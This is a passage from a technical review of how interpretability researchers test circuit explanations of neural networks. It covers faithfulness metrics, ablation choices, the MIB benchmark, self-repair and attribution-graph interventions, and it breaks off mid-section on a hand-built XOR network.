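### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual test for a circuit is to keep it and ablate everything else. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, typically the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

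where "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty model, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model. The score can go above 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, and below 0 if the circuit does worse than the empty model.

Suppose a researcher ablates with values from a corrupted prompt, and the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty model and 3.3 for the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the researcher uses zeros instead, the full model still scores 4.0, but the empty model might score −1.0 and the circuit 1.5. The same circuit's faithfulness is then (1.5 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.5. Values from the corrupted prompt still carry information it shares with the original, such as grammar, and the circuit may need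 some of that information.

*Interpretability in the Wild* used two further criteria for its indirect-object circuit. One is completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, including backups. Researchers test this by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. Suppose head A adds 2 to the answer's logit, and head B adds 2 only when A is missing. A circuit that contains only A has a faithfulness of 1. But removing A lowers the circuit's score to 0 and leaves the full model's score at 2, so the circuit is incomplete.

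A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Checking this by removing one component at a time can give the wrong answer. For example, removing component B may change nothing while component A is present, even though B is essential once A is gone. A component therefore counts as necessary if removing it matters after some set of the others has been removed. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million possible sets, so researchers can check only a small number of them.

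### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit. They decide:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
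- whether to corrupt a run on the original prompt or repair a run on the corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Some of these choices change what is being tested. To show that a circuit is enough to produce the right answer, a researcher can run the original prompt and corrupt every edge outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore the original values of the circuit's components. With the second method, the restored information can leave those components through any connection, including ones outside the circuit, so a circuit with important edges missing could still pass.

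*Interpretability in the Wild* reported that its circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. The researchers replaced each head's output with an average, except at the token positions where the circuit uses that head. The 87% is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, without subtracting the empty model's from either. Calculated this way, the two results in the example above would be 82.5% and 37.5%.

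Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable choices. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Ablating at every token position gave lower scores, and so did replacing averages with values from single corrupted prompts, although for edges that difference was not statistically significant. Some combinations scored above 100%. Others scored below 0%, which means the circuit assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The original researchers had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well above 100%.

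A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%, while averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. For the indirect-object circuit, averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores than the published method.

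Results on individual prompts can also be poor when the average is good. With the ablation method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model scores the two names almost equally. The circuit also did consistently better on prompts that mention the two names in one order than in the reverse order. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

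They also showed that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt of a given length, so replacing the edge's values with those from another prompt changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Replacing the values with zeros destroys the positions, so the circuit must include the edge. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods that used values from other prompts, but they compared the results with the circuit for zeros and concluded that all three methods fell short. All three scored perfectly when compared with the circuit for values from other prompts.

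Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Ablating with zeros suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 predicts that a name comes next. Ablating with averages over similar prompts suits a researcher who takes that prediction for granted and wants to know how the model selects the right name. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation.

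### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score of 0.8 also doesn't show whether a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the criteria into statistical tests with pass marks. Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the inputs and lower on the other half. The tolerance is ten percentage points either way.
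- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from known programs compiled into tiny transformers, and researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models. In the table, "later year" is the task with the dates of a war, and "docstring" is the one with Python documentation.

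| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits come from GPT-2 small. Induction and docstring, which did better, come from much smaller models. The failures show that the published circuits are not ideal, but the equivalence test is an odd measure of how far off they are. A circuit that always scored 1% below the model would fail because it never scored above it, while a circuit with large errors would pass if those errors were evenly split between too high and too low. The passes are also weak evidence, because a circuit passes when the data don't rule out that it is ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often poor circuits pass the equivalence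 and independence tests.

Their other tests compare each circuit with random ones, and the published circuits did much better on these. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

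Shi and colleagues found that, for both GPT-2 circuits, ablating the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by. They could also remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about 50% from the later-year circuit without much effect on faithfulness.

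Also in 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for inputs on which the indirect-object circuit does badly. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the pair found the circuit can fail systematically even on harmless inputs of the kind it was meant to explain. In 2026, Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt and found that the circuits fell into families. A single circuit for the whole task may therefore average over several mechanisms, which might explain these failures and would also help to explain why Miller and colleagues found such large differences between prompts.

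Another response has been to test the intermediate steps as well as the output. Palumbo and colleagues object that well-known formal tests of explanations, such as causal scrubbing, mostly compare final outputs and don't directly check whether the intermediate steps match. They compare these steps, and also replace parts of the model with the corresponding steps of the explanation to check that the answer stays the same. The checks take little computation because they only involve counting mismatches on a test set. But researchers have to supply a translation between the model's vectors and the explanation's terms, which is difficult when the model is a large language model.

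### The MIB benchmark

Research groups each tested circuits in their own way, so nobody could say which method found the best ones. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fixed the prompts, corrupted prompts and scoring rules to compare methods on equal terms. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing two-digit arithmetic, and answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion).

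MIB tests each method at several circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they defined two scores:

- The **circuit performance ratio** (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, even above 1, so it suits a researcher looking for components that help the model do the task.
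- The **circuit-model distance** (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness is 1. Zero is best, so it suits a researcher who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour, mistakes included.

For example, if a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, its CPR is 1.5 and its CMD is 0.5. If their faithfulness is 0.5 at every size, the CPR falls to 0.5 but the CMD is still 0.5.

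The table gives CMD for some of the methods. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of every edge from gradients, and node attribution patching does the same for whole components.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
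| Node patching with averaged gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The version of EAP-IG by Hanna and colleagues that blends the two prompts had the best average on both scores, but it was not the best on every task. Plain EAP, for instance, did slightly better on the harder science questions.

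Methods that choose edges did much better than methods that choose nodes. Across all the tasks and models, CMD ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 for EAP and from 0.28 to 0.69 for node attribution patching. Part of this gap arises because MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges in order to compare the sizes of both kinds of circuit. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, about 1.3% of the total, so a node circuit limited to 1% of the edges can't include even one such head. The comparison shows that edges describe a circuit more compactly, but not that node methods identify the wrong components.

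Exact patching measures the true effect of each edge, which EAP only estimates, yet on Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.49, far worse than EAP's 0.15. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching, since it is so slow. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, and the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing thousands together. Accurate scores for individual edges therefore don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

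The benchmark also favours methods that resemble its own test. It ablates with values from corrupted prompts, and circuits found with the same kind of ablation scored better than those found by ablating with averages, as Mueller and colleagues expected. Information flow routes, which use no corrupted prompts, did worse than random circuits in three of the eleven combinations of task and model, but this may partly be because they measure something different from what the benchmark tests.

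A low CMD is also weak evidence that circuits small enough to read are faithful. The score is an area over all sizes, so circuits with up to 1% of the edges (already about 325 edges in GPT-2 small) contribute only about 1% of it. If every such circuit had a faithfulness of 0 and every larger one had a faithfulness of 1, the CMD would be about 0.01, as good as the best results on the benchmark.

### What later entries changed

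Later in 2025, the organisers invited other groups to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit-finding methods submitted by three teams. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, and its best combination had the highest CPR on all three problems the team entered. On indirect objects in GPT-2, that combination scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact edge patching.

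Another team noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive on some examples and negative on others. They resampled the data repeatedly, dropped the edges whose sign was unstable, and filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that had the largest positive scores. This lowered CMD slightly on several tasks, for example from 0.02 to 0.01 for indirect objects in Qwen-2.5. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, CMD was 0.45 with this method and 0.14 with EAP-IG. The remaining team scored whole paths instead of edges. On indirect objects, the path method's CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.57 for Qwen-2.5.

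Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly wins and that the best one depends on the metric. The competition did not consider running time, and the teams left many combinations of model and task blank. Node methods also look better on CPR than on CMD. Node patching with averaged gradients had the highest CPR on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2 (1.71) and Llama-3.1 (1.87).

CPR values this high mean that the circuits do the task better than the full model. For indirect objects in Gemma-2, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits favour the right name about three times as strongly as the model does. These circuits help find components that support the right answer, but they don't describe how the model behaves. EAP-IG also has a CMD of 0.04 on this task, but circuits with that CMD would have a CPR between 0.96 and 1.04, so the two results must come from different circuits. A method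 can therefore rank first on both metrics without finding any circuit that does well on both.

Neither metric depends on whether anyone understands the circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks only test whether a method finds the right components. It proposes a benchmark for the next step, in which AI agents must explain what each component does and how they work together.

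### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A high score for a small circuit could be a warning sign if the search optimised for both small size and a high score. The clearest evidence comes from the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025, which are trained so that all but a small fraction of their weights are zero. They then prune the model for a narrow task by searching for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the task error low. The resulting circuits are often simple enough to read in full.

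A later replication confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary ones at the same error, and that the circuits look interpretable. It also found four kinds of evidence that these circuits can describe the model inaccurately.

The pruning method found a circuit for a nonsense task. In the ordinary version of the task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and continues with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the right continuation is "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning changes none of the model's weights, yet the circuit it found for the nonsense version was right more than 95% of the time. That circuit had about 30 nodes, while the ordinary version needed about 10 for a similar error rate. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something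 else.

Some circuits left out a step that the model performs. When the original model chooses a pronoun, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, so the circuit doesn't show that step. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole sentence gives the right answer.

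Some nodes also had different meanings in the circuits than in the original model. In a circuit for a simplified indirect-object task, one node had negative activations on women's names, but in the original model it had positive activations on men's names. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but its activation in the original model did not predict whether a sentence was a question.

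The last kind of evidence comes from testing pruned circuits on new prompts. In the simplified indirect-object task, a sentence mentions two people, and the model has to end it with the pronoun for the first, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". All the prompts used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a shortcut worked just as well as matching the first person's gender: choosing the opposite gender to the second person's. The full model is right 81% of the time when both people have the same gender, so it can't be relying on the shortcut. Out of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low enough error to count. Many of these produced circuits that used only the shortcut and almost always chose the wrong pronoun when the two people had the same gender.

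Part of the problem may be the normalisation effect that Oskin found in his ablations. The last normalisation step scales up whatever remains after pruning, so a few nodes that each write a little of the answer can look sufficient. Fixing the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits. In the larger of two models, it also made the circuits better at prompts with two people of the same gender, but in the smaller model it made them worse.

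A broader explanation is that a search over many nodes can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel. The output then stays correct even though the circuit has lost much of what the model does. One suggested remedy is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible, instead of ablating all of those nodes at once. A circuit that depends on cancellation should fail under some of these subsets. The choice of subsets needs limits, though, because an unrestricted search for damage could also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

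These results are evidence against the pruning method, but not necessarily against weight-sparse training, since a better search might find faithful circuits in the same models. The results come from small models and three simple tasks. They may also apply less to attribution graphs, because researchers prune those by influence instead of searching directly for low error on a task. This is only an expectation, which researchers could test by looking for new prompts on which a graph makes a clearly wrong prediction, as the shortcut circuits did.

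## Evidence from predicting the effects of interventions

A circuit's faithfulness score covers all of its components together, so errors in the scores of individual components can go unnoticed. Researchers can also test an attribution one prediction at a time by removing a feature from the original model and checking whether the output or a later feature changes as predicted. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", for example, features for "Digital" and "Analytics" feed a group of features that promote "DA". If the graph describes 18L correctly, suppressing the features for either word should weaken that group, and Ameisen and colleagues found that it did.

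Intervention tests matter most for attribution graphs, because the edges are exact only for the local replacement model, a rewritten copy of the original model that researchers build for one prompt. One successful example doesn't show how often the copy's predictions hold in the original, so Ameisen and colleagues also measured agreement between the two across many features.

### Traced and direct credit compared

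Researchers ablated every feature on 20 prompts and used KL divergence to measure how much each ablation changed the model's predictions. They checked how well three scores predicted these effects: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its influence on the output through all paths in the graph. Influence correlated most strongly with the ablation effects, followed by the direct edge and then activation.

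This is the closest to a like-for-like comparison of traced and direct credit. Both were tested on the same features, prompts and ablations, so the improvement over the direct edge must come from following credit through later features. The direct edge is also a stronger baseline than direct logit attribution because it includes routes through attention heads to the final position.

However, the test doesn't show whether either score predicts which way the answer's logit will move, because influence ignores signs and the KL divergence is never negative. The correlation can also be high when the predicted sizes are wrong, as long as larger scores go with larger effects.

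Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar test between pairs of features. They ablated each feature in the graph, recorded how much the activations of later features changed, and compared these changes with the ablated feature's influence on each later feature. One concern was that inactive features might switch on and dampen the effect. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but little influence.

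### How closely the copy follows the original

Ameisen and colleagues tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same change in it and in the original model, then comparing how their internal states responded. They changed the residual stream at one token position by adding a random vector, adding a feature's encoder vector, or altering an earlier feature. They think altering a feature is the most realistic, because a random vector may point in directions the model hardly uses.

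One layer later, the copy's response and the original's had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the original's response, it can't be lower than 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 at that angle. The measured error is close to this minimum, so the copy got the size of the response roughly right, and most of the error was in its direction.

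The agreement got worse over later layers. The directions drifted apart gradually, but the sizes became badly wrong, particularly for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with more features. Ameisen and colleagues suspect frozen normalisation is the cause. The original model rescales its residual stream after a change, while the copy keeps the scale from the unchanged run. They conclude that their graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers after a change, but much less well many layers later. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to trace credit through many layers.

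Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLPs' outputs more accurately, but the directions of their responses to interventions matched the original model's slightly less well. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) matched those directions about as well as CLTs did and had lower error one layer after the intervention. Errors then grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs than in CLTs, possibly because a CLT's features can write directly to distant layers without going through other features. CLTs have much higher replacement scores than PLTs but had no clear overall advantage in this test.

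### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

The results also depend on how researchers remove a cross-layer feature. Suppose a feature writes 1 to the MLP output at each of layers 2 and 3, in the same direction. In the original model, the MLP at layer 3 writes its 1 only because it reads the 1 from layer 2. Removing the feature should lower the total from 2 to 0.

The obvious method, subtracting 1 at each layer as the model runs, double counts the feature's effect. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 already stops layer 3 from writing anything, so subtracting another 1 at layer 3 leaves a total of −1, and the feature appears to have an effect of 3 instead of 2. This error can become much worse when a feature writes to many layers.

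Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem with constrained patching. They calculate the new MLP outputs in advance (0 at both layers in this example) and fix them at those values over a chosen range of layers. After that range, the MLPs run normally. But fixing the outputs also overwrites knock-on effects inside the range. If the change at layer 2 would have had another effect on the MLP at layer 3, the test misses it.

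The choice of range therefore affects the result. The "Analytics" features in the acronym graph act mostly through features in layer 13 and later. If the range includes those layers, the later features can no longer pass on the change, so the effect on "DAG" should shrink. If the range covers the whole model, every MLP output is fixed, leaving nothing to test.

Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range so that they can respond to the change. This includes knock-on effects, but only as the replacement model computes them. It also encodes and decodes the features repeatedly, so errors can cascade. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because it isolates edges better.

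Some of the predictions are almost certain to be correct. The direct edge from feature F to feature G is calculated from F's decoder vectors, G's encoder vector and the frozen attention patterns. Removing F while keeping the same attention patterns repeats nearly the same calculation on G's input, and agreement is guaranteed if the range ends at the layer where G reads. The test is informative when it measures whether the change in G then affects later features and the output as the graph predicts. The correlation of 0.72 includes both pairs with direct edges and pairs connected only through other features, so some of it reflects this built-in agreement.

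In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effects. For each group, they chose the end layer that gave the largest effect on the logit. Setting a feature's activation to zero often didn't change the output meaningfully, so they had to reverse it instead. In the acronym graph, reversing the single feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had a minor effect, while multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear one. They suspect their interventions capture each mechanism only partly. A graph could pass these tests even if its edge weights were far from the true values.

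### When other components compensate

An ablation can also have a smaller effect than an attribution predicts because the rest of the model compensates for it. This self-repair is why the logit in Oskin's ablations fell by only about half as much as the direct scores implied.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model recalling facts. They ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured every layer's direct effect on the answer. Another layer compensated for the ablated one, and late MLPs pushed down the model's most likely token. The compensation surprised them because it appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so encourages backups.

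Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads. In Pythia-1B, they replaced each head's output with its output on another text and recorded the change in the correct next token's logit, across a million tokens of text. If nothing else in the model reacted, the logit would fall by the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the logit falls by only 0.4, self-repair accounts for the other 0.6. To exclude noise, they also looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of several models had some self-repair, but it was incomplete.

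Some of this compensation comes from components that normally work against the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. The researchers ablated all three and compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. If xᵢ is head i's contribution before the ablation and yᵢ its contribution after, its share of the self-repair is

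shareᵢ = (yᵢ − xᵢ) / Σⱼ (yⱼ − xⱼ)

Two "negative heads" accounted for 39% of the total. At least one of them normally lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. Once the name movers are removed, that head has less to suppress, so it lowers the logit less.

Other heads act more like backups, and ordinary ablation is bad at finding them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways of finding eight known backups among the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the three name movers. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model placed a backup above a randomly chosen non-backup about 60% of the time, little better than chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%.

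### Switches and counterweights

In these cases, compensating components may switch on after an ablation, or they may already have been reacting to the ablated component. In the example used throughout, A writes 2 to a direction u and −1 directly to the answer, and B turns the 2 into 3 for the answer. We can add a component C, which writes nothing in the normal run and 1.5 to the answer when A is absent.

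| Removed | B writes | C writes | Answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A now lowers the logit by only 0.5, although A contributes as much as before.

C could be a switch that writes 1.5 whenever u falls below 0.5, or it could follow the formula 1.5 − 0.75u. Both give 0 when u is 2 and 1.5 when u is 0, so ablating A can't distinguish them. Halving what A writes to u would reveal the difference, because when u is 1 the switch still writes 0, while the formula gives 0.75.

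Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of test in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false, using pairs that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their value on one statement to their value on its partner. At each step, they measured the contribution of later parts of the model, such as individual neurons, to the verdict.

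Of the 81 later units the researchers tested, 68 responded to the change, and their contributions followed roughly a straight line. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the main neurons' signal and opposed it less as it weakened. The other 16 passed the signal on. The researchers fitted the lines at three points, and the lines predicted the contributions at points in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. They therefore argue that self-repair is mostly opposition that was present before the ablation. The final normalisation, to which Rushing and Nanda had attributed part of self-repair, explained at most 4.5% of the effect here.

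The evidence for counterweights is good but narrow. Ahmad and colleagues selected the units for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The lines are also straight only between the two statements' natural values and flatten out beyond them. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. Some components may therefore still switch on.

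Tracing can in principle account for counterweights, but not for switches. If C follows the formula, A's effect through C is −0.75 × 2 = −1.5. A method that traces this route gives A a total of 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which matches the ablation. If C is a switch, it is off in the normal run and small changes in u don't affect it, so gradients and graphs of active features miss C and give A a score of 2.

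In practice, attribution graphs also miss some compensating effects, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. *Copy Suppression* reports that the name movers change how much the compensating heads attend to the names, which a graph with frozen attention can't include. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention when they perturb the original model, and constrained patching keeps the MLPs in the patched range of layers from changing their outputs in response. Their tests therefore block much of the self-repair that an ordinary ablation would allow, and probably overstate how well the graphs predict ablations.

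### Which number is the right credit

With C in the model, either 2 or 0.5 is a defensible score for A. The score of 2 describes what happened on this prompt, when C wrote nothing and the whole logit came from A and B. The score of 0.5 describes how much the answer depends on A. Explaining the answer requires the 2, but anyone trying to stop the model from giving that answer needs to know that removing A will barely help.

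Ameisen and colleagues lean towards crediting the contribution. They point out that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary, especially when several work in parallel. But a graph that gives A a score of 2 still wrongly predicts the effect of an ordinary ablation. A fairer test of that score would ablate A while holding C at its normal output, and the logit would then fall by 2.

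The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each component's effect over the possible orders of removal. Removing A first lowers the logit by 0.5, and then removing C lowers it by 1.5. If C is removed first, the logit doesn't change, and then removing A lowers it by 2. The averages are 1.25 for A and 0.75 for C, which add up to the logit of 2. This treats A and C evenly, but it gives C credit for an answer it didn't contribute to. It also doesn't predict the result of any single ablation.

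### Scores for sparse autoencoder features

SHAP is a widely used attribution method based on Shapley values. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether its scores for sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small predict the effects of changing those features. The scores measure each feature's contribution to the output of a probe trained to recognise a film review's sentiment, but Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects in GPT-2 itself, as the change in the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful".

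The researchers used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation to score 116 features for a probe with one hidden layer. The three methods ranked the features fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The researchers then increased each feature's activation at the last token to measure its effect. The size of the scores correlated with the size of the effects at about 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.20 for gradient times activation. The signs of the scores did not predict the direction of the effects, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.03, none statistically significant. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

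Part of the failure on direction may come from averaging the scores over 2,000 sentences. The researchers also used a linear probe, for which all three methods reduce to the same formula:

score = weight × (mean activation on test sentences − mean activation on background sentences)

Both sets of sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference should be near zero and its sign should be mostly sampling noise. The probe's weights alone predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. Scores for individual sentences also did better than averaged ones, although their correlation was only about 0.14 for active features of the linear probe.

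Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested sentences whose sentiment they had changed by deleting the only sentiment word or adding a phrase such as "it was wonderful". SHAP scores ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time after an insertion, but only 52% of the time after a deletion. GPT-2's logits still moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model's output. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Attribution graphs have a related weakness, since by default they leave out inactive features, even when the suppression of one explains the answer.

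This is weak support for scoring features at one layer, but it doesn't show that tracing would do better. The low correlations may partly reflect differences between the probe and GPT-2 rather than errors in the scores. The study covers one layer of one small model. Its results were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the test with ten random samples of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

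### Interventions in an image generator

*DifFRACT* tests attribution graphs in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates an image from a text prompt in four steps. Each graph explains the activation of one feature at one step. The researchers used a graph to form a hypothesis, then scaled the features it identified up or down, often in small groups, while the model generated images. They used an exploratory search to choose which features to explain, so their case studies are not a random sample.

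The researchers judged the interventions by the finished image, and in ten experiments the people labelling the images didn't know which intervention had produced them. In one experiment, a graph traced a feature for reflections at layer 12 mainly to a similar feature at layer 11. Suppressing the layer 11 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. As a control, they suppressed two other layer 11 features with about 1% of the first one's direct score, and all 85 images stayed the same, so the graph had correctly distinguished the feature that mattered from the other two.

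The attributions also predicted that suppressing text features would have more effect in early steps than in late ones, since the share of attribution from the text side of the model fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. The prediction was right, but earlier researchers had already found, without graphs, that these models rely on the text mainly at the start.

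The most useful experiment compares the graph with simpler ways of choosing features. FLUX tends to make some objects red even when the prompt asks for another colour, as when it asks for a white stop sign. Suppressing a single feature for red helps, and the researchers compared ways of choosing three more features to suppress with it, using eight prompts and 30 images per prompt.

| Choice of the three additional features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
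|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None (red feature only) | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's features had the highest success rate, but their lead over features that are often active together with the red one was not statistically significant. They also destroyed the object less often, so tracing seems to have helped mainly by avoiding side effects. However, one person labelled all the images, and the researchers had already seen the graph's features work on three of the eight prompts.

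These experiments don't test whether the sizes of the scores are accurate. In most of them, the researchers multiplied activations by factors between −15 and −80, which pushed the activations far outside the model's normal range. At such strengths, a feature with a small true effect could still change the image, and the local linear description behind the graph may no longer apply.

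## Evidence from models whose mechanism is known

When an intervention on an ordinary language model contradicts an attribution, the attribution may be wrong, but the model may also have compensated for the change, or the replacement values may have disrupted something unrelated. Researchers can't tell which because nobody knows the model's mechanism. They therefore also test their methods on models with a built-in mechanism, where an attribution that contradicts the mechanism is wrong. They build these models by choosing the weights by hand or by training a network to follow a given program.

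### A computation with two steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a hand-built network that exposes a weakness of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The network has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the output is true for 4 of the 16 input combinations.

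The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For any other combination of a and b, e is 0. One of e and f is therefore 1 when a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 when c and d differ. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so they are not in superposition.

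With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a CLT trained on all 16 inputs reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature, although each layer had 32 features available. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four combinations for which the answer is true, and they wrote the results for both layers at once. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the outputs that didn't apply.

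We can see why one step is enough by writing the function differently:

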